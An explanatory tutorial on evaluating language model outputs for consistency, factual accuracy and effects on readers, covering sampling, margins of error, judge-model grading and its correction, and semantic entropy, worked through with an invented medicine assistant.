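# Evaluating language model outputs for internal consistency, factual grounding and effects on readers

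## Three questions to ask about a model's output

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies use these models to build chat assistants, search tools and customer services. A tester can ask whether a model's output agrees with its other answers, whether it matches the facts, and how it affects the people who read it. A model may do well on one question and badly on another, and each question needs its own method.

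### What an output is

The prompt is the whole text a model receives. It usually contains more than the user's question, because the company that runs an assistant adds hidden instructions, earlier parts of the conversation and sometimes documents from a search. An output is the text the model returns to one prompt on one run, so ten runs give ten outputs, even if all ten are identical. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce counted words this way in a passage that Corcoran quotes in *Syntactics* (2007). Twenty appearances of "the" on a page count as twenty words, although English has only one word "the". Every error rate depends on such a count, because it is calculated by dividing by the number of outputs or of statements within them.

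The same prompt can give different outputs because the software that runs the model usually makes random choices. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Most assistants draw each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so *Opinion paper. Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (Lepori, Andersen and Donnay, 2025) simplifies when it describes the result as the most probable sequence of tokens.

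Suppose a model is about to state a number of tablets, and "four" has a probability of 0.7 and "six" 0.3. Two runs will then disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A setting called temperature changes these probabilities. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of "four" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and the chance of disagreement falls to about 0.26.

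Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, outputs can vary. Computers round numbers, and the rounding may shift slightly with the other requests a machine is processing, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. One changed token early in an answer then alters the probabilities of everything after it. Careful prompt wording can make outputs more alike, but as Lepori and colleagues point out, it does not remove the random variation, so a single output is only one sample of what the model could produce.

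### The three relations

An output is consistent if it agrees with the model's other outputs, whether or not any of them are true. A tester needs only more outputs from the same model to measure consistency.

A statement is factually accurate if it agrees with how the world is. To check this, the tester needs a source outside the model, usually a reference answer, which the makers of the test treat as correct. A long output may mix right and wrong statements, so testers split it into claims that they can check separately. They also need to check that each name has a referent, meaning the person, paper, law, product or event it should pick out, because a model can cite a paper that nobody wrote. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a reply such as "I don't know." It contains nothing to check, so the tester has to decide how to count abstentions before calculating any rate.

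A reader effect is a change that a text causes in what a reader believes, understands, trusts or does. It takes the most work of the three to establish, because showing that the text caused the change requires real readers and a comparison with similar people who read something else.

### Morris's division of the study of signs

The American philosopher Charles Morris made much the same distinctions. Morris (1938), in *Foundations of the Theory of Signs*, identified three parts of the process by which something works as a sign: the sign, what it refers to, and its effect on an interpreter. In one of his examples, a traveller prepares for a region that a friend's letter describes. Morris divided the study of signs into semantics, which covers their relation to the objects they apply to; pragmatics, which covers their relation to interpreters; and syntactics, which covers their formal relations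 to one another. The division became standard in linguistics, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Charles Morris*. Jia (2019), in *Foundations of the Theory of Signs (1938)*, objects that it suits only language and fails for such things as gestures and traffic signals. This limitation matters little when every output consists of words.

Morris also accounted for names without referents. He held that a sign designates a kind of thing, and that a kind may have no members. A person can therefore reach into the icebox for an apple that is not there, just as a reader can search a library for a paper that a model invented. His pragmatics is also close to the study of effects on readers. In another definition, which Withalm (2007) reproduces in *Charles W. Morris*, pragmatics deals with the "origin, uses and effects of signs".

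The parallel with Morris's scheme is loosest for consistency. Many people take syntactics to mean grammar. Lepori and colleagues, who apply the scheme to language models, treat syntax as the rules for well-formed text and rate the models' command of it as excellent. But grammatical text can still contradict itself, as when a model writes both "Take it with food" and "Take it on an empty stomach" about the same drug.

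Morris used "syntactics" to mean something wider than grammar. He drew on Rudolf Carnap's logical syntax, which, as the review *Carnap on Logical Syntax* (1938) explains, has rules for forming sentences and for deducing one sentence from others. In *Fundamentos de la teoria de los signos*, the Spanish translation of his monograph, Morris credits this kind of analysis with exact accounts of contradictory sentences and even of synonyms. But those accounts depend on explicit rules, and everyday English has no complete set of them. Corcoran defines syntactics as the study of signs apart from their meanings. A tester can't compare a model's answers without considering their meanings, so testing for consistency also involves a good deal of semantics. For example, "at most four tablets" and "no more than 2 grams" agree if a tablet holds 500 milligrams, but the two phrases share no words.

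*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for models that write Russian. It groups criteria by whether a grader looks at the text alone, compares it with the user's request, or compares it with outside data. This scheme has no separate level for readers, but it does cover whether a reply answers the request, which Morris's does not. With the three relations used here, a grader would find fault with a true reply to the wrong question only by considering the reader, who doesn't get the answer.

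### Coherence and correspondence

Philosophers have disagreed about whether truth is a relation between a statement and the world or between a statement and other statements. According to the correspondence theory, it is a relation to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Bertrand Russell as saying in 1912 that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact". According to the coherence theory, a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements.

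Some early coherence theorists took "coheres" to mean only "is consistent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains that this is too weak, because two statements can each be consistent with the same set of statements and still contradict each other. For example, if a model's outputs in a test have so far all concerned doses, "keep the tablets in the fridge" and "never put the tablets in the fridge" are both consistent with them. Stronger versions of the theory require the set to entail the statement, or the statements to explain one another.

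Russell also objected that the statement "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of statements, though nobody thinks it is true. Coherence theorists answer that the set has to be one that people actually believe, and nobody believes the set that includes the murder. This is a fair reply in philosophy, but it doesn't help a tester who compares an output with the same model's other outputs, because those are whatever the model returned, not necessarily what people believe. If the model picked up a common mistake in training, it can repeat the mistake every time, and the repetitions will agree with each other.

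Without settling the dispute, a tester can adopt the view that the encyclopedia attributes to Nicholas Rescher, that coherence is a good but fallible test of truth. For example, Lepori and colleagues mention a 2024 evaluation in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, labelled citations at least as consistently as human annotators but predicted the human labels poorly.

Checking an output against the world is also indirect. The tester compares it with a reference answer, which is another text, and the pharmacist who wrote that answer may have made a mistake. An accuracy score is therefore only as reliable as its reference answers. Otto Neurath, who edited the encyclopedia in which Morris's monograph appeared, was among the philosophers who argued for a similar limit, that nobody can step outside their own beliefs to compare a statement with the bare facts. It does not follow that truth is coherence,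 because a statement could match the facts without anyone being able to know that it does.

### Four answers about one medicine

A hypothetical assistant answers the public's questions about medicines. The public now uses version A, and the assistant's makers want to replace it with version B if tests support the change.

The tester asks version A four questions about Telvadin, a painkiller that is also invented. Adults may take at most four tablets in 24 hours and should take them with food. The drug is related to ibuprofen, and both can make a stomach ulcer bleed. The tester asks each question 20 times, then shows one output per question to 100 readers and checks what they believe afterwards. All the figures are invented.

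| Invented answer | Runs out of 20 with this meaning | True? | Readers out of 100 whom it leaves with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults can take up to six tablets in 24 hours." | 20 | No | 88, that six tablets are safe |
| "Take Telvadin with food." | 11 | Yes | 4, that food does not matter |
| "Telvadin contains no ibuprofen." | 20 | Yes | 71, that it is safe with a stomach ulcer |
| "One tablet mends a broken leg overnight." | 20 | No | 0 |

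None of the four answers passes all three tests. A tester who checked only consistency would accept the answers about ibuprofen, the broken leg and six tablets, but reject the true advice about food. One who checked only facts would accept the answers about food and ibuprofen, and one who checked only readers' beliefs would accept those about food and the broken leg.

The last column makes the advice about food look better than it is. All 100 readers saw the true output, but nine other runs returned "Take Telvadin on an empty stomach". In ordinary use, 9 people in 20 would get the wrong advice, so an experiment with readers should use several outputs for each question.

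The sentence about ibuprofen is true, so a fact-checker would find no fault with it. But people who know that ibuprofen is bad for an ulcer read that Telvadin contains none and wrongly conclude that they can take it. Only asking readers what they believe reveals this mistake. The zero for the broken leg means that nobody believed the claim, but the claim may still have reduced readers' trust. Someone who has read it may ignore a correct warning from the same assistant a minute later.

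### Accuracy and source support

Many assistants answer from documents, so evaluators can also check source support, which is whether a given document backs a statement. People easily confuse this with factual accuracy. Source support is one form of what researchers call grounding, a word with several other uses.

Suppose the Telvadin leaflet has a misprint that gives the limit as six tablets instead of four. If the assistant summarises the leaflet faithfully and answers "six", the answer is supported by the source but false. If it answers "four" from what the model learned in training, the answer is true but the leaflet doesn't support it. Which answer counts as the failure depends on what the tester wants to find out. Someone checking whether the assistant reads its documents properly will object to "four". For a patient, the dangerous answer is "six", and the remedy is to correct the leaflet,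 since the model did what its makers wanted.

The same difference affects hallucination rates, because a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Suppose the invented assistant makes 50 claims. The leaflets support 45 of them, but 3 of those are false because the leaflets are wrong. Of the 5 unsupported claims, 4 are true and 1 is false. The hallucination rate is 10% (5/50) if testers count unsupported claims, 8% (4/50) if they count false claims, and 16% (8/50) if they count claims that are unsupported, false or both. All three rates are reasonable to publish, so a reader needs to know which formula each tester used before comparing two models.

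### The order of work

The tester first collects the outputs and checks the grader, which may be a person or a language model (called a judge model). The tester checks consistency next because this requires no reference answers. The tester repeats each question, rewords it, and then asks questions whose answers logically constrain one another.

The tester then checks the facts by comparing short answers with reference answers and checking long answers claim by claim, then checks the sources and whether everything the output names exists. Comparing these results with the consistency results can show how well agreement between answers predicted correctness.

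Experiments with readers cost the most, and they are easier to interpret when the tester already knows which outputs are true. They measure first what people come to believe, and then whether people trust the right answers. Ratings and simulated readers are cheaper, but the tester needs to know when they can replace an experiment. The makers of the assistant need that information before they can choose between A and B.

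## Collecting the outputs and checking the grader

The makers of the invented medicine assistant have to choose between versions A and B. Before the tester can score either one, someone has to decide which questions to ask, how to run the models and who or what will grade the answers. A careless decision about any of these can make A and B score differently for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Choosing the prompts

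Prompts can come from real users or from a benchmark. Real users' prompts include the spelling mistakes and missing details that the assistant will have to handle, but somebody has to write reference answers for them. A benchmark comes with reference answers and often with other models' scores, but it may cover things that users never ask about, and a model trained on its questions may score higher than it would on new ones. If the benchmark is too easy, both versions will score near 100% and the test can't distinguish them.

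Official advice on these choices is recent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, then read some of a benchmark's questions to see whether it measures that. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide for comment in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft also covers how to analyse and report results.

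If developers are still adjusting the assistant's hidden instructions, they need separate questions for that work and for the final score. Otherwise the instructions may suit those questions and little else. The International Network suggests running trials on two to five questions, using 70% to 80% of the set for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and developers with a very large set can keep more for the final score.

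### Fixing the settings

The tester should normally run each version as the public will use it, with the same hidden instructions, documents and settings. A test of the best a model can do may need a different setup, such as a prompt written specially for that model.

The record should include the exact model version and the date, because a company can change a model without changing the product's name. It should also name the provider, because some providers store a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory, which can make its answers worse. The International Network advises evaluators to keep every prompt and output along with the settings, and to do a small trial run first to catch faults.

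Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they produce before the answer. More effort generally raises scores and costs more. If A ran at high effort and B at low, the difference in their scores would be partly due to the setting.

A model with web search may find the benchmark's answers online, so the International Network recommends blocking internet access where the task doesn't need it. But if the assistant the public uses searches medicine leaflets, a test without that search measures a different product. In that case, the tester can leave the leaflet search on and block the rest of the web.

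Lowering the temperature makes outputs more alike, but it can also change average accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce random variation unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right in 70% of runs and another in 40%. At a temperature of zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from one third to 1 across the questions. The same model's average accuracy is then 67% at a temperature of 1 and 75% at zero.

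Setting the temperature to zero also doesn't remove the small rounding differences that can change an output. These can come from batching, in which a provider's computer processes several customers' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the rounded result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

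### The margin of error

Suppose version A answers 1,000 unrelated questions and gets 80% right. Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p of n independent answers, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. In about 95% of such tests, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the tester reports 80% plus or minus 2.5 points.

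This calculation gives too small a margin when the answers come in related groups. Suppose the 1,000 answers come from 200 questions, each in 5 wordings. If A gets the Telvadin limit wrong in one wording, it will probably get it wrong in the others. The within-question correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the results for different wordings of a question are related. At 0, the result for one wording doesn't help predict the others, and at 1, all five are right or all five are wrong. With an average score of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, A gets a second wording right 92% of the time if the first was right, but only 32% of the time if the first was wrong.

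For groups of m answers, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.4, about 1.84, so the margin is about 4.6 points instead of 2.5. The 1,000 answers contain as much information as 294 unrelated ones. Asking each of the 200 questions only once would have given a margin of 5.5 points, so the 800 extra answers narrowed the margin by less than one point. If those 800 answers had been to new questions, the margin would have been 2.5 points.

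Miller gives a formula for groups of unequal size and applies it to real results. The correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the simple one on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns that a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

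Repeated runs of the same prompt also form a group. Averaging them reduces the effect of random token choices, but can't make up for having too few questions. Miller considers a test in which a model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one run, and four reduce it by half. No number of runs reduces it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions the test includes. A test of consistency needs more runs because it measures the variation between them.

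With few questions, even the simple formula is unreliable. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never fail. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every accuracy equally likely gives a range from about 84% to nearly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. By that standard, HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, is too small for them, though Miller uses it in an example.

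The right margin of error also depends on what the tester wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report, separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The margin for all similar questions is wider because it includes the uncertainty from sampling questions, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general. The makers of the invented assistant need the wider margin because the public will ask questions that are not in the test.

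### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Some questions are hard for every model. If versions A and B answer different sets, one may get more of the hard ones. If both answer the same set, the tester can compare them question by question, which removes most of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty.

Suppose the two invented versions each answer the same 500 unrelated questions. A gets 400 right (80%) and B gets 420 (84%). If the tester treats the scores as coming from separate tests, the margin on the four-point difference is about 4.8 points, so B might be no better than A. But suppose both versions were right on 384 questions, both were wrong on 64, only B was right on 36 and only A was right on 16. The tester scores each question as +1 if only B was right, −1 if only A was right and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average score gives a margin of 2.8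 points, so B's advantage is between about 1 and 7 points.

Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever the data allow it, because it gives a narrower margin of error without extra testing, as long as the two models tend to do poorly on the same questions. If each question has five wordings, the tester can average the differences within each question and treat each average as one observation.

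### People, exact match or a judge model

The simplest grader is a short program that checks whether the output matches the reference answer. This works for multiple-choice questions and for some numbers and names. It is less useful for an assistant that writes in sentences, because "no more than four a day" is correct but doesn't match "4 tablets in 24 hours".

People can grade such answers, but they are slow and don't always agree. Suppose two pharmacists grade the same 100 outputs. Both pass 72 of them, both fail 12, and they disagree on 16, with each passing 8 that the other fails. They agree on 84%, which sounds high, but each of them passes 80% of the outputs. Two people who passed 80% at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

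κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. With a kappa of 0.5, the pharmacists should probably discuss the 16 cases and clarify the grading instructions before anyone uses their grades to test a judge model.

A judge model can grade thousands of sentences quickly, but its errors are often systematic. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several that earlier studies found. Judge models tend to give longer answers higher marks and to grade too generously. When they compare two answers, the order can affect the result, and so can an answer's emotional tone or its appeals to authority. If version B writes longer answers than version A, the bias toward length will make B look better. The tester can check for order effects by having the judge compare each pair in both orders.

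Maia Polo and colleagues also adjust for such differences. They use a small set of human ratings to estimate how the judge's scores differ from people's, accounting for features such as length. With six judge models and two benchmarks, this brought the scores closer to the human ratings. The correction makes a judge more like the human raters, who have biases of their own. For facts about medicines, ratings from a pharmacist who checks the leaflet are a better standard than ratings from users who choose the answer they prefer.

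A model's skill at answering questions is a poor predictor of its skill at grading. In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) studied 14 models on tasks such as recognising that a question rests on a false assumption. Many models judged answers more accurately than they produced them, and success at judging an item did not reliably predict success at answering it. The tasks concerned appropriate wording and logic, so the numbers don't carry over to medical facts, but the findings are a reason to test a judge's grading directly.

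### Testing the judge

The basic test is to have people and the judge grade the same outputs. Suppose pharmacists grade a random sample of 200 outputs from version A and find 150 right and 50 wrong. The judge passes 135 of the 150 right answers, a sensitivity of 0.9, and fails 40 of the 50 wrong ones, a specificity of 0.8. These two figures are more useful than overall agreement, because a judge that passed everything would agree with the pharmacists on 75% of the outputs while catching no errors.

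A second test uses answers that the tester has deliberately corrupted, so the errors are already known. In 2025, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues applied this method at EURECOM, a French research centre, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* ("Can we trust the judges?"). They took 100 questions and reference answers from a Google dataset of search queries. A language model paraphrased each answer without changing its facts, then made four more versions with more and more errors. In an answer about American independence, 4 July 1776 became 5 August 1776 and then 5 August 1781, and in the last version British rule became Spanish rule.

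The EURECOM team then checked whether each grader's scores fell as the errors increased. They used Kendall's correlation, which compares answers two at a time and is −1 if the more corrupted answer always gets the lower score. Six judge models had correlations between −0.70 and −0.86. Three systems that split an answer into claims and check each one did better, at −0.94 to −0.96. Llama 3.3 reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 as part of a claim-checking system, so the advantage did not come only from better models. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading, often marked down correct answers or penalized wrong ones too little.

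The judges in this experiment were fairly small, openly available models, and current ones may do better, so the procedure is more useful today than the exact scores. Some of the corruptions were also flawed because they changed only a side detail and left the answer to the question intact. Two evaluators compared 80 of the corruptions with an expert's versions without knowing which were which. They rated most pairs as equally good, but they gave the same verdict on only 41 pairs, compared with 36 expected by chance (a kappa of 0.11). That figure reflects how hard it was to tell the two kinds of corruption apart, not how well people agree about facts.

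For the invented assistant, the tester could change "at most four tablets" to "at most six", or delete the warning about stomach ulcers. The test should also include reworded correct answers, because a judge that fails every answer would catch every error too. Errors the tester introduces may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own, so the specificity used in the correction below should be measured on real outputs.

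### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge now grades another 1,000 unrelated outputs from version A and passes 74% of them. This pass rate includes right answers that the judge accepted and wrong answers that it missed. If θ is the true rate of right answers, then

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.74 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.7

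or about 77%. In numbers of outputs, about 771 of the 1,000 are right and the judge passes 694 of them. It also passes 46 of the 229 wrong ones, which makes 740.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. Without it, this judge overstates accuracy below two thirds and understates accuracy above it. It also shrinks differences, so a true gap of 10 points between two versions appears as 7.

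The corrected score needs a wider margin of error because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates from only 200 outputs. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for the pass rate, but the margin on the corrected 77% is about 7.5 points once the uncertainty from the human grades is included. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

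The tester could also ignore the judge and use the pharmacists' grades alone, or combine the two. Prediction-powered inference combines them by starting from the human result, 75%, and adding a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new outputs (74%) and on the sample the pharmacists graded (72.5%). With a fraction of 0.65, which suits a judge of this quality, the estimate is 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.015, or about 76%.

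| Invented example: 200 human grades | Estimated accuracy of version A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 75% | ± 6 points |
| Judge's pass rate, corrected for its errors | 77% | ± 7.5 points |
| Human grades, adjusted with the judge's | 76% | ± 5 points |

The correction does worse than the human grades alone, although it also uses the judge's grades on 1,000 more outputs. Lee and colleagues found the same with real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of their seven judge models was accurate enough there for the corrected score to vary less than a score based on human grades alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for the judge.

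### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is known as Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose grades are unrelated to the answers. The closer J is to zero, the more the division magnifies any error in the estimates. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes 1.4 points when J is 0.7 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates in the human-graded sample differ from those in the test. Lee and colleagues show that it still works when the two sets contain different shares of right answers, as long as the sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That condition is doubtful when A and B write differently. Suppose both versions are right 77% of the time, but B's mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.8 for A and only 0.6 for B. The judge passes 73.9%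 of A's outputs and 78.5% of B's. If the tester corrects both with the error rates from A, the scores become 77% and 83.6%, which widens a false gap from 4.6 points to 6.6.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case with real models. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. J was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

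Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, with human grades for each model, put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equal, the difference in their J values could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma about 9 points behind, so a similar J for both models doesn't make it safe to share error rates.

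The tester should therefore have people grade a random sample of outputs from each of A and B, and calculate the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each version. Fiedler recommends publishing these figures with their margins, along with the number of human grades and whether the scores are corrected. If J is low for either version, or clearly differs between them, the makers should make a weaker claim or pay for more human grading.

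## Asking the same question again and in other words

The simplest test of consistency is to ask the same question several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The tester then groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they agree.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Suppose the tester asks version B of the invented assistant ten times how many Telvadin tablets an adult can take in 24 hours. Four answers give the limit as four tablets and three give it as 2 grams, which is the same amount because each tablet contains 500 milligrams. Two answers give the limit as six tablets and one gives it as eight, so the ten answers have three different meanings.

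*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. "At most four tablets, with food" entails "at most four tablets", but not the other way round, so the two go into separate groups. A program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. An answer that matches none starts a new group. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, each in both directions.

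Either a small language model trained to recognise entailment or a judge model can compare the answers. Kuhn and colleagues gave their entailment classifier the question as well as the answers, because an answer such as "Four" means little by itself. They checked the classifier against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and its accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

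### Pairwise agreement and semantic entropy

Pairwise agreement is the share of all pairs of answers that have the same meaning. If ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning, 22 of the 45 pairs match (21 in the group of seven and 1 in the group of two), so the agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. This estimates the chance that two people who ask the same question will get answers with the same meaning.

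Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, it is

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)

or about 0.80. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same and about 2.3 (ln 10) if all ten differ.

Kuhn and colleagues used the model's probabilities for the answers instead of counts. In one of their examples, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are three separate answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped together. Some companies don't reveal the probabilities, so in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also tried using counts, which worked about as well.

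| Invented example: sizes of the groups | Pairwise agreement | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 6, 4 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 (the seven wrongly split) | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| 9, 1 (the seven and the two wrongly merged) | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The second and third rows have the same agreement, although one model splits its runs between two answers and the other gives one usual answer and three stray ones. Entropy distinguishes them because it gives more weight to rare meanings. But it is harder to interpret, and its maximum depends on the number of answers, so the tester can't compare a figure from ten runs with one from twenty. Neither measure accounts for which group of answers is right or how far apart the meanings are, so an answer of 40 tablets would count the same as an answer of eight.

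### Errors in the grouping

The last two rows of the table come from the same ten answers as the first. If the classifier doesn't account for the amount in each tablet, it separates "four tablets" from "2 grams" and the agreement drops by more than half. If it treats four and six as the same answer, version B looks much more consistent than it is.

Programs often separate answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". Their program put the two in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of heating ice that failed the test because they gave the facts in a different order.

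For *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini answer 131 questions 100 times each, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. On the questions where the person found only one meaning, an entailment classifier judged 89% of answer pairs to have the same meaning, and GPT-4o mini, used as the grader, judged 80% to. A perfectly consistent model would therefore have scored only 0.8 to 0.9 for agreement. The error is probably larger for long answers because they contain more side details that can differ, so if B writes more than A, it may look less consistent for that reason alone. The tester should group a sample of each version's answers by hand.

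Some researchers avoid entailment by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings. This tolerates differences in phrasing, but it could also group "at most four tablets" with "at most six tablets", because the texts are similar. The result also depends on how close two answers must be to share a group. When McCabe and colleagues relaxed that limit in one of the methods they tried, agreement with the human grouping fell from 82% of pairs to 66% on questions whose answers had several meanings.

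### Too few answers

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, a sample of ten can miss a meaning. If 5% of version B's outputs give a dangerous limit, ten runs will include none of them about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Entropy estimated from a small sample is therefore too low on average. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, but with ten answers it still varies a good deal between samples.

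McCabe and colleagues borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If n answers fall into k groups and f of those groups contain a single answer, one estimate of the true number of meanings is

kn / (n − f) = (3 × 10) / (10 − 1)

or about 3.3 instead of 3. They combined this with a second estimate to correct the entropy. For five models and four sets of questions, the corrected entropy from ten answers was always closer than the ordinary one to the entropy from 100.

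### Making and checking paraphrases

People who want to know the same thing will ask for it in different words. To test this, the tester needs paraphrases, which are rewordings that leave the right answer unchanged. (Negating a question is a different test, because then the answer should change.)

It is hard to reword a question without changing its meaning. "What is the most Telvadin an adult can take in a day?" and "How much Telvadin should an adult take in a day?" look alike, but the first is about the limit and the second is about the usual dose. Changing even one word can change the meaning. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while replacing it with "book" leaves only one that makes sense.

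In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write several paraphrases of each question, varying the structure or the tone. They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it was hardly a rewording. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to check whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate classifier to check whether it and the original entailed each other. Finally, people looked at about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% asked the same thing, depending on the dataset.

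Even a low rate of faulty paraphrases matters when each question has several. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty and each question has five, about 23% of the sets contain at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.95⁵), and the model may be right to answer it differently. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used two judge models to screen its paraphrases. Each judge checked that a paraphrase kept the meaning and the task's constraints, was natural English and really changed the wording, and an objection from either was enough to exclude it. The researchers also read 50 of the paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. With 262 prompts, they detected no reliable change in the behaviour of four models, though they point out that other rewordings might still have an effect.

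### Separating wording from chance

Two outputs may differ because the wording changed or because any two runs can differ. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests judge models with reworded instructions, warns that a simple count of disagreements mixes the two causes. The tester therefore needs to run the same wording several times as a baseline. If version B's answers agree in 80% of pairs with the same wording and 72% of pairs with different wordings, the change of wording accounts for about 8 percentage points of the disagreement.

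Faghih and colleagues reduced random variation by always taking the most probable token. They tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and compared each model's result for the original wording with its most common result across all wordings. Average accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less. But the result changed on up to 23% of questions, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases had mixed results.

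On factual questions, a "result" here was a label of correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two different wrong dates counted as agreement, which makes a model look more consistent than it is. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-3.5's label changed in 21.8% of cases, but it was right on only 9.1% of the questions in their original wording and 6.8% by majority. At least a quarter of the changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and an abstention.

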